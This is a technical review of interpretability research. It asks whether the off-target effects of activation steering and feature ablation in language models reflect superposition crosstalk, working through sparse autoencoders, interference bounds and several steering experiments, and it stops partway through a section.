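# Off-target effects of activation steering and feature ablation as evidence of superposition crosstalk

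## Features, superposition, steering and ablation

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Ablation removes part of the activations. Researchers use both to control models and to find out what a given part of the activations does. Both tend to change more than intended, and these unintended changes are called off-target effects, or side effects.

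Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a clear case of off-target effects. The company's researchers had extracted millions of directions from the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet and automatically labelled each one by the kind of text that activates it. They steered the model along a direction labelled "gender bias awareness", at strengths from −5 to 5, and scored its answers on BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes. Gender bias rose by 10%, and age bias rose by 13%, although the direction does not necessarily respond to text about age bias. In the same experiments, a direction for anti-abortion views raised the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a direction for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%.

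One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that neural networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions of different features have to overlap. Steering along one direction would then also slightly change the features that overlap with it. If that is right, side effects follow from the way the model stores information, and measuring them is a way of observing superposition. But the researchers may instead have picked a direction that stood for something broader than gender bias. In that case, the age-bias result would be evidence that the direction was mislabelled and would hardly bear on superposition. The same post also reports that, in preliminary tests, rewording the prompt produced side effects comparable to those of steering, which complicates the superposition explanation because rewording a prompt doesn't involve adding a vector to the model's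 activations.

### Features as directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. Because the residual stream runs straight from the input to the output, a vector added halfway through the network is available to all later layers.

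A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three: any function of the input, any property a human could understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last of these without insisting on it. The working assumption in what follows is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the direction $w_i$, the activation is roughly

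$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

A later layer measures feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with a read direction $r_i$. In the simplest case $r_i = w_i$, but the two can differ. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same.

### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a small cosine is acceptable, though, it has room for vastly more, and the number grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. The cost shows up when a layer reads a feature. With directions of length 1, and $r_i = w_i$,

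$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The first term is the correct value. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes to the reading in proportion to its overlap with feature $i$.

Sparsity makes this tolerable. A sparse feature is absent from most inputs (most text does not mention dogs), so on any given input only a few terms of the sum differ from zero, and a nonlinear step can filter out a small remainder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible example in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each is present, with value 1, independently and with probability $p$. A positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. This reading is correct unless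 both are present, when they cancel and it misses both. The total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Reserving the dimension for one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an expected squared error of $p$. For features present one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, a fifty-fold difference. The nonlinear filter is essential here because a purely linear reading never explains more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

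Small networks do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on five features. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) supports some of these findings by proving bounds on the reconstruction error of similar networks, which are tightest when features are very sparse. The evidence for superposition in large language models is more indirect. These models seem to represent far more concepts than their residual streams have dimensions, which would make superposition unavoidable if each concept has its own direction. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear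 how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks, so independent evidence would be useful, and side effects are a possible source.

Many individual neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, but this is weaker evidence of superposition than people often assume. If two features lie along the axes of two different neurons, and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron will respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so no information is lost, and pushing along one doesn't change the reading of the other. In the residual stream, the axes have no special status, because one could rotate every activation, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and have the same model, so only the angles between feature directions matter.

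In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. But two feature directions can also overlap in a layer with more dimensions than features, so finding an overlapping pair does not establish superposition.

### Where the directions come from

To steer or ablate a feature, one first needs an estimate of its direction. There are two usual sources.

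The older and simpler one is the difference-of-means vector. The experimenter runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{trait present}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{trait absent}).$$

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions, recording the activation at the answer letter so that the paired prompts differ only in which answer the model has "chosen". It also uses a cruder contrast, between harmful and harmless instructions, to find a direction for refusing requests. With either contrast, anything else that differs on average between the two sets of prompts also ends up in $v$.

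The other source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It needs no labelled examples. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k z_k\, d_k .$$

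Here $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry $z_k$ is a latent, and its decoder direction $d_k$ is the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training penalises both reconstruction error and latent activity, so the SAE learns to use few latents at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. No latent describes the remaining variance, which can be up to 35%. The "gender bias awareness" direction comes from this work.

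This report distinguishes latents from features, although much of the literature calls latents "features". A latent is a product of the SAE's training and may not match anything the model uses. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that was automatically labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff". When they turned the latent down and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

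Each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, which can differ. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the decoder direction as the better estimate of the feature, because the encoder only has to detect the feature and its weights may pick up other signals. Most work on steering also uses the decoder direction.

### Four interventions

Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$, from either source:

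$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

The sign of $\alpha$ determines whether the push is towards the trait or away from it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer, whereas Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds it only at the final token of a short text. This difference alone is a reason to compare side effects across papers with some care.

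Clamping sets an SAE latent to a chosen value $c$. Jørgensen and Hansen, who follow Templeton and colleagues, encode the activation, overwrite the one latent, decode, and then add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

$$h' = h + (c - z_k)\, d_k .$$

So clamping is steering with a strength that depends on the input. With $c = 5$, clamping adds 5 on a token where the latent is inactive and subtracts 3 where the latent is already at 8. Duan uses plain addition to avoid this change of sign. The word "clamp" is not always used this way. Ronge and colleagues use it for adding a multiple of the latent's own value, and their coefficient for the coffin sentence was −20. By that formula, the latent ends up at −19 times its normal value, whereas switching it off would set it to zero.

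Latent ablation does switch it off. It is clamping with $c = 0$, and it subtracts only what the latent itself was contributing:

$$h' = h - z_k\, d_k .$$

Directional ablation removes the activation's whole component along a direction. With $\hat{v}$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\, \hat{v} .$$

Latent ablation and directional ablation are easy to confuse, but they have different effects when features overlap. On a token where the latent is inactive, latent ablation does nothing, while directional ablation still removes anything that lies along $\hat{v}$, including the parts of other features that overlap it. Directional ablation also sets the component along $\hat{v}$ to zero, as if zero were its normal value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that it often isn't, because typical activations are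 far from zero and most behaviours are normally present to some degree.

### Off-target effects and crosstalk

An off-target effect is any change in features or behaviour other than the one the experimenter intended, whatever its cause. Including a cause in the definition would assume the answer to the question these effects are meant to help settle. Ong and colleagues take this approach when they steer one behaviour, score the output on 67, and count every significant change in the other 66 as a side effect. Across three models, they found side effects in between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested, so the gender-bias case is not an isolated one. Other papers use different terms for much the same thing. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses "entanglement" for cases where an intervention on one safety behaviour unintentionally affects others. Goyal and Daumé discuss off-target effects in terms of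 "specificity", and separate damage to fluency and unrelated abilities from damage to behaviours closely related to the target.

Crosstalk, or interference, is a narrower category than off-target effects. It is a change in one feature's reading that comes only from its overlap with another feature's direction. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the reading of feature $j$ by $\alpha\,(r_j \cdot v)$ before any later layer acts. If $v$ is exactly the direction of another feature, that change is crosstalk. Its expected size depends on the number of features and the number of dimensions they share.

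Actual measurements rarely isolate this quantity. Duan steers with a decoder direction $d$ and counts how many latents of a second SAE, further along in the model, move by more than a threshold. For a small push, the change in downstream latent $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j(h) \cdot d ,$$

where the gradient $\nabla u_j(h)$ is the direction in which latent $j$ is most sensitive to the activation at the point of steering. This looks like the crosstalk formula, with the gradient in place of the read direction. But the second SAE sits two layers later in GPT-2 small and four layers later in Llama 3.1 8B, so the gradient also contains everything the layers in between compute. A large value may mean overlap, or it may mean that the model uses the steered feature to work out the other one.

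That second possibility, in which later layers process the steered feature and pass its effects on to other features, is one of three alternatives to crosstalk. It can occur even if the original directions were perpendicular. The second alternative is the size of the push, since a large enough vector in almost any direction can move the activations outside the range in which the model works properly. The third is a misleading feature label, as with the "coffee" latent, where the apparent side effect is a direct effect of what the experimenter steered. Anthropic found that general-knowledge scores held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond, and the rise in age bias occurred inside that range. The size of the push is therefore the least likely explanation of that result, but crosstalk, later processing and a misleading label all remain possible.

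## What superposition predicts when a direction is amplified or removed

If crosstalk causes side effects, we should be able to predict which features will move and how far. As before, feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and a unit direction $w_i$, and later layers measure it with a read direction $r_i$.

### Steering

Adding $\alpha w_i$ to the activation shifts the reading of feature $j$ by $\alpha\,(r_j \cdot w_i)$. This shift doesn't depend on the input, so it is the same on every token, whether or not feature $j$ is present, and it changes sign when $\alpha$ does. In the simplest case, where $r_j = w_j$ for every feature, $r_j \cdot w_i$ is the overlap between the two features, so steering $j$ by the same amount would shift the reading of $i$ equally.

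The effect of the shift depends on how the next layer uses the reading. Suppose the layer responds only to readings above a threshold of 1, and feature $j$ is absent. At an overlap of 0.2, a push of 8 moves the reading by 1.6, so the layer responds as if feature $j$ were present. A push of 4 moves the reading by only 0.8, which is too little to trigger a response. The critical push is the threshold divided by the overlap, which is 5 here and would be 50 at an overlap of 0.02. If a feature is already above its threshold, the layer responds to any increase in its reading, including the 0.8 from a push of 4. Crosstalk therefore predicts that as the push grows, the layer's response rises in a straight line for features that are present, but stays flat before rising for features that are absent. A push of −8 would instead switch on absent features that have a negative overlap with $w_i$.

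There is some evidence for thresholds of this kind. In toy models, large weights combined with negative biases filter out interference. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same signature in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The weight statistics suggested that the first quarter of the fully connected layers use much more superposition than the rest. But training fits such thresholds to the interference that ordinary text produces, so they may not filter out the interference that a steering vector adds.

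Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two SAE latents as the product of their overlap, how often both are active, and the average product of their values when they are. Two latents that never occur together therefore have zero effective interference, even if their overlap is large. Steering can create interference between them, because it adds $w_i$ on every token the experimenter chooses, including those where feature $j$ is present. In SAEs trained on the activations of Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams also found that the most constrained designs selectively reduced overlap among latents that were active together. If language models do something similar, the largest overlaps will be between features that rarely occur together in ordinary text, and steering will make them occur together.

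### Ablation

Ablation is different because it removes something that was already causing interference. Take an activation with two features present, $h = f_i w_i + f_j w_j$, with overlap $c$ and $r_j = w_j$. Before ablation, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + c f_i .$$

Directional ablation subtracts the whole component along $w_i$, which is $f_i + c f_j$. This leaves

$$h' = f_j\,(w_j - c\,w_i), \qquad w_j \cdot h' = f_j\,(1 - c^2).$$

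If the latent matches the feature exactly in direction and value, ablating it subtracts only $f_i w_i$. The reading is then the correct value, $f_j$.

With $c = 0.2$, $f_i = 5$ and $f_j = 3$, the reading for feature $j$ starts at 4, although the true value is 3. Directional ablation of feature $i$ lowers the reading to 2.88, and latent ablation lowers it to 3. Both remove the crosstalk from feature $i$, but directional ablation also removes a fraction $c^2$ of feature $j$'s strength, or 4% here. An experimenter who records only changes will log a drop of 1.12 or 1 and may count it as a side effect, even though both ablations bring the reading closer to the true value.

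Exact latent ablation is the same as steering with $\alpha = -f_i$, so it can't change other readings by more than the feature was already contributing to them, and it has no effect where the feature is absent. Steering has no such limit because $\alpha$ can be any size. If crosstalk is the main cause of side effects, ablation should have smaller side effects than steering, at least when $|\alpha|$ is larger than the feature's usual value.

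The main way this prediction could fail is if later layers have learned to correct for the interference. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ usually occur together, and a later layer subtracts 1 from its reading of $j$ to compensate. If an experimenter then ablates $i$, the interference disappears but the layer still subtracts 1, so it gets 2 instead of 3. Trained encoders can learn such corrections. Costa and Tolooshams derive a balance condition for SAEs in which a latent's bias can cancel the average crosstalk it receives while active. This makes a similar correction in a language model plausible but doesn't show that it happens, because an SAE encoder is not a layer of the model.

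Directional ablation has a separate problem with the average activation, which, as Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose pointed out, is often far from zero. If the average component along $w_i$ is 20, removing it shifts the reading of $j$ by −4 at an overlap of 0.2, even on tokens where neither feature is present. *Steering the Language Axis (2026)*, which studies the direction that controls a model's output language, avoids this by removing only the deviation from the mean activation $\mu$:

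$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot \hat{v}\big)\,\hat{v}.$$

Measured side effects of ablation are hard to compare with the prediction unless the experimenter has made this correction or checked that it is small.

### How much overlap to expect

An overlap of 0.2 makes for easy arithmetic, but is it realistic? Let $n$ now be the number of features and $m$ the number of dimensions. If $n$ is larger than $m$, directions of length 1 must satisfy

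$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

Shi and colleagues sketch a short proof. The dot products form an $n \times n$ matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when $m$ of them equal $n/m$ and the rest are zero, which gives $n^2/m$. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting $n$ for the diagonal leaves the bound.

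A common size for an SAE dictionary is $n = 16{,}384$, and the residual stream in Google's Gemma 2 2B has width $m = 2{,}304$. For these values, dividing the bound by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square overlap of at least about 0.019. At that overlap, a push of 8 shifts a reading by 0.15. If 100 other features are present with equal strength, and their overlaps with feature $j$ have random signs, their ordinary interference disturbs its reading by about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.019 = 0.19$ times that strength. Steering at eight times that strength would add slightly less.

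The bound is also close to what one gets without any careful arrangement. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. Their overlaps are roughly normally distributed, so it's possible to estimate how many absent features a push would switch on if each had a threshold of 1:

- A push of 8 needs an overlap of 0.125, six standard deviations out, and should switch on none of the 16,384.
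- A push of 16 should switch on about 22.
- A push of 24 should switch on about 370.

If the feature directions are spread out, steering should affect almost no unrelated features up to some strength, and then a rapidly growing number of them as the strength increases. In the model's outputs, this would look a lot like general damage from steering too strongly.

The number of features is hard to estimate from their typical overlap. In 2,304 dimensions, the lower bound on that overlap is 0.015 for 4,608 features and 0.021 for a million. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and read linearly can grow exponentially with its width. A model could therefore have a huge number of features in superposition while every overlap stayed small.

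But the bound limits only the total squared overlap, which can come from a few large overlaps. Suppose the 16,384 features fell into about 105 mutually perpendicular groups, each with some 156 features in 22 dimensions. The typical overlap would be about 0.2 within a group and zero between groups, and the total squared overlap would be about the same as in the most even arrangement. A push of 8 along one feature's direction would then shift the other 155 features in its group by about 1.6, up or down, and leave the remaining 16,000 or so unchanged. Large shifts at moderate strengths need clusters of this sort. Superposition allows such clusters but doesn't require them, so small side effects wouldn't refute it, and predicting large ones requires an extra assumption about how the features are arranged.

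### When read and write directions differ

So far, the derivations have mostly assumed that later layers read a feature along the same direction that writes it. If they don't, the overlap between two write directions can be a poor guide to crosstalk. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which have an overlap of 0.6. Suppose the model reads feature 2 along $w_2$ but reads feature 1 along $r_1 = (1, -0.75)$, so that $r_1 \cdot w_1 = 1$ and $r_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$. Then steering feature 1 by $\alpha$ shifts feature 2 by $0.6\alpha$, but steering feature 2 doesn't shift feature 1. Crosstalk can therefore be asymmetric, so the asymmetric side effects that some experiments have found don't rule it out. If the model also read feature 2 along $r_2 = (0, 1.25)$, there would be no crosstalk in either direction, even though the overlap would still be 0.6.

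This trick works because there are two features in two dimensions. With more features than dimensions, no choice of read directions can remove all the crosstalk. The matrix of products $r_j \cdot w_i$ has rank at most $m$. If each feature reads its own value correctly, so that $r_i \cdot w_i = 1$, the diagonal sums to $n$. The squared entries of such a matrix must total at least $n^2/m$. The diagonal contributes $n$ of this, so the off-diagonal part is at least $n(n-m)/m$, as before. Separate read directions can move crosstalk to pairs of features where it does little harm, but they can't lower this minimum. The products $r_j \cdot w_i$ are therefore better evidence of superposition than the overlaps between write directions, because a model with dimensions to spare could choose read directions that cancel the effect of those overlaps.

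### Interference weights

The same products appear in work on how features connect. A layer's weights act on dimensions or neurons, but multiplying the matrices together gives the effective weight from one feature to another, called a virtual weight. In the simplest case it is $r_j \cdot w_i$. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that if the features on both sides are in superposition, the weights between them must be too. Some virtual weights then reflect connections that lower the model's loss, while others are interference weights, which exist only because the features share dimensions.

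Olah and colleagues' first toy network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and has to reproduce each one. An ideal version would connect every feature only to itself. The trained network computes with $U = W^\top W$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so the off-diagonal entries of $U$ are the overlaps between different features. Olah and colleagues trained a second copy from a different random seed and compared the weights. The real weights, on the diagonal, were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights, off the diagonal, were unrelated. This suggests testing whether retraining a model from another seed changes the side effects, as it should if incidental overlap causes them.

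In the note's more complicated network, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random set of connections to reproduce, real and interference weights overlapped in size. The note describes its results as very preliminary, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same overlap in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output pushes the model to predict "utions" next, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the predictions worse, but it does little harm because other paths through the model outweigh it. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token.

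Steering could upset this arrangement. It multiplies a feature's contribution through all of its virtual weights, both real and interference, in contexts where the contributions that usually oppose it may be missing. A weight that is harmless on ordinary text might then have a visible effect. Turner and colleagues did not test steering, so this is an inference from their result. They found that the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful and exceeded any harmful ones by a factor of ten or more. This suggests that side effects of moderate steering are more likely to come through useful connections, although one tiny model is weak evidence.

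### Which inner product

The overlap between two directions is their cosine, which depends on the choice of inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training does not determine this choice at a model's output. The model predicts the next token from the dot products of its final activation $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$. If we replace every $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, every dot product stays the same and so does every prediction. But the angles among the token vectors can change, so two concepts can be perpendicular in one version of the model and overlap strongly in another that behaves identically.

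Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product by meaning. Concepts that can vary independently, such as male/female and English/French, should be perpendicular. Under some assumptions, this leads to

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma',$$

where the covariance is taken over the vocabulary. They estimated directions for 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, apart from clusters of related ones. They then multiplied the male/female direction by $\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ and added the result to the final activation. This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" and left "King" against "king" unchanged.

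Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) dispute how much this confirms. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they object that this kind of perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Multiplying by the inverse covariance evens out the spread of the token vectors, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space with an even spread are nearly perpendicular anyway. The objection at least partly applies to the steering result too, because the change in "King" against "king" is an inner product between the male/female direction and the difference between those two token vectors. The result still shows that side effects depend on the choice of vector, whatever the reason the inner product works.

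*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) attributes the difficulty to treating steering vectors, which are displacements, as the same kind of object as probes (linear classifiers that read a property from the activations), which are measurements. Software stores both as lists of the same length, but they change differently under $A$. The product of a measurement and a displacement, $r_j \cdot w_i$, does not change. The prediction for steering therefore avoids the inner-product problem if one computes it from read and write directions. A cosine between two steering vectors, or between two SAE decoder directions, is only a proxy for this product.

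Confusing the two objects can also cause side effects directly. Researchers often train a probe and then steer by adding its weights to the activation. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a "type mismatch". Their alternative, dual steering, moves the model's expected token vector along the probe's direction instead of moving the activation. They prove that, under certain conditions, dual steering produces a given change in the target concept while changing the rest of the output distribution as little as possible. In Gemma-3-4B, they took a prompt that the model would continue with verbs like "maintain" and "operate" and steered it towards the third person. Adding the probe vector shifted some probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, whereas dual steering shifted it directly to "maintains" and "operates". A better vector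 can therefore avoid some side effects of probe-based steering, and these shouldn't count as evidence of superposition. Both papers led by Park study representations that feed directly into the output probabilities, while most steering takes place in middle layers, where there is no equally simple formula.

### When related features overlap on purpose

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap between directions can be useful, although it is usually treated as a drawback of limited space. The researchers trained small networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the networks gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clear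 clusters of related words. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

In this arrangement, steering "December" raises the reading of "Christmas". That is crosstalk by the definition used here, even though the two features are related and their overlap is not accidental. So side effects on related features are not enough to show that later layers cause them.

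Ablation should also be less clean the more a model relies on useful overlap. In the limiting case, where a linear reading recovers every word exactly, a word contributes on average $m/n$ of its own reading. With $m = 1{,}000$ dimensions and $n = 10{,}000$ words, this is one tenth, and the other nine tenths come from related words. Removing "December" would then take away part of a correct reading of "Christmas". The trained networks were less extreme because they also filtered out some interference.

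Other data lead to the opposite arrangement. Olah and colleagues tested two sets of 100 features, with two random features from only one set present at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. Features that never occurred together overlapped most, because their overlap did not increase the loss. The features that crosstalk affects therefore depend on the statistics of the training data, and relatedness is a weaker clue than it first seems.

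### Telling the causes apart

The table compares crosstalk with the other possible causes. The random-direction column refers to a control in *Steering the Language Axis* that adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. In the 2,048 dimensions of that paper's model, these random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the direction under study. The last column assumes that the experimenter removes the steering vector's component along the affected feature's read direction, then rescales the vector to its original length.

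| Cause | As the push grows | Steering $j$ and measuring $i$ instead | Affected features | Random direction of equal length | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk, directions spread out | Tiny proportional shifts, then many absent features switch on | Equal shift if read and write directions match | Mostly unrelated | Similar number of shifts, in different features | Effect disappears |
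| Crosstalk, directions clustered | Same pattern, but large shifts at smaller pushes | Equal shift if read and write directions match | Few, often related | Much weaker | Effect disappears |
| Later layers | Proportional at first, then any shape | Often no effect | Related through what the model computes | Weak | Effect remains |
| Size of the push | Little effect, then a sharp rise | No particular link between the two | General damage | Similar damage | Effect remains |
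| Wrong feature | Rises together with the intended effect | Depends on what both directions represent | Related to the direction's real meaning | Weak | Depends on the error |

A random-direction control can show that an effect is specific to a particular direction. But if a random vector does as much damage as the real one, the cause could be either the size of the perturbation or crosstalk spread across many features, since random vectors overlap with features about as much as spread-out features overlap with each other. Separating these explanations requires checking whether the features that changed were the ones that overlapped with the random vector.

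Removing the overlap also can't distinguish crosstalk from a steering vector that mixes two features, because taking out the second feature removes the side effect in both cases. An SAE can produce such a mixture even when the model's own features are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two perpendicular features, where the second occurs only when the first does. The SAE can activate fewer latents by using $w_1 + w_2$ as the decoder direction for the second. Its two decoder directions then have an overlap of 0.71, and steering the second latent by 8 moves the first feature by 5.7.

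The steering formula is true by arithmetic at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector, but the claim that these shifts explain the changes in later layers could be wrong. The most direct evidence against crosstalk would be a side effect that stayed the same size when the experimenter removed the overlap and kept the steering vector's length the same. It would also count against crosstalk if features with almost no overlap moved as much as those with a lot, or if small steering vectors had large effects on features whose readings they barely shifted. Side effects that recur in models trained from different seeds would be evidence against incidental overlap, but not against useful overlap, which comes from the data and should recur too. If ablating a feature disturbed other features more than steering of the same size did, crosstalk could explain this only in combination with learned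 corrections, useful overlap or an uncorrected average activation.

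## Experiments that steer one feature and measure overlapping ones

The most direct test of crosstalk is to choose two features by their overlap, steer one and measure the other. Gong, Lai and colleagues did this in *Signal in the Noise* (2025, later revised), using pairs of SAE latents with unrelated descriptions. Duan tested whether latents with many close neighbours disturb more of the model when steered. Both found a link between overlap and the effects of steering in at least one model, but both measured overlap between SAE latents, and the model's own features may be arranged differently.

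### Steering latents with unrelated descriptions

Gong and colleagues used two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, which have public SAEs for every layer, each with 32,768 latents. They measured the overlap of two latents as the cosine between their decoder directions. To measure similarity of meaning, they had GPT-4o-mini describe what activates each latent, embedded the descriptions with a text-embedding model, and took the cosine between the embeddings. They then grouped latents with similar descriptions and paired only latents from different groups. To check whether the result depended on how strictly they defined "unrelated", they repeated the grouping at four similarity cutoffs, from 0.40 down to 0.15.

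The researchers sampled 480 target latents in GPT-2 Small and 180 in Pythia-70M. For each target, they picked latents to steer from five bands of overlap: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.4 to 1. They steered about 7,200 latents in GPT-2 Small and 2,700 in Pythia-70M. A target qualified only if it had unrelated neighbours in every band, so these targets are unusual. When the researchers clustered latents by overlap with a cutoff of 0.4, the vast majority of clusters had a single member.

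Overlaps in the top band are also much larger than evenly spread directions would produce. Random directions in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.044, so an overlap of 0.4 is about nine standard deviations above the mean. In one layer that Gong and colleagues describe, 14.5% of pairs had an overlap above 0.1, compared with about 1% for random directions. If these overlaps reflect the model's features, the features are clustered, and steering at moderate strengths could cause large crosstalk.

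To measure the effect on a target, the researchers used sentences in which its words were likely to come next. For each of these words, DeepSeek-V3 wrote three unfinished sentences, such as "After a long flight, we finally arrived in" for "London". Let $T_f$ be the tokens that activate the target latent to more than 80% of its maximum. The main measure is

$$c(O, T_f) = \sum_t O(t)\, \max_{t' \in T_f} \cos(E_t, E_{t'}),$$

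where $O(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ and $E_t$ is the token's embedding. Every token contributes to the score according to how closely it resembles one of the target's tokens. The effect of steering is the relative change in $c$. A second measure simply adds up the probabilities of the tokens in $T_f$.

Steering a latent with more overlap moved the output further towards the target's words, in both models and at every cutoff. Gong and colleagues also ran two regressions. The first used overlap to predict $c$ after steering, controlling for the similarity of the descriptions, the type of layer, and $c$ before steering. The second used overlap to predict the relative change in $c$, with the same controls except $c$ before steering. In both, more overlap still predicted a larger effect. In one of their examples, steering Pythia-70M with a latent for certain surnames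 raised the probability of "Berlin" after "In the next week, we will go to" by 2.5 percentage points.

On the main measure, the effects were roughly a hundred times smaller in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. Many GPT-2 targets barely responded even when the researchers steered them directly, and excluding those targets reduced the gap to about tenfold. A smaller test on Gemma-2-2B gave effects between the two, so model depth doesn't explain the difference.

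### Word similarity and tuned strengths

A change can score well on the main measure even if few readers would call it a move towards the target. In another of the paper's examples, from GPT-2 Small, the target latent is for expressions of sadness and the steered latent is for "positive or negative event outcomes". With the prompt "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly", steering brought "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" into the ten likeliest next words and pushed out "bad" and "guilty". Words for pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to have similar embeddings, so a shift from sad words to happy ones can still score well. It is also doubtful that event outcomes are unrelated to sadness. The second measure avoids the embedding problem, and high-overlap latents produced roughly hundredfold relative gains on it in all three models, but such a gain can still be small in absolute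 terms if the starting probability was tiny.

The choice of steering strength is a bigger problem. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried strengths between −20 and 20 and kept the result that moved the output furthest towards the target. Taking the best of many attempts gives a positive average even for a direction unrelated to the target, so the size of the effect means little by itself. The comparison between bands is more informative, because the researchers searched the same way for every band and for a baseline of random latents.

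However, the most specific prediction of crosstalk is that reversing the steering direction should reverse the effect. The averages can't show whether this happened because the search can take the best result from either sign. They also don't show how the effect grew with steering strength, which would help to separate crosstalk from general damage.

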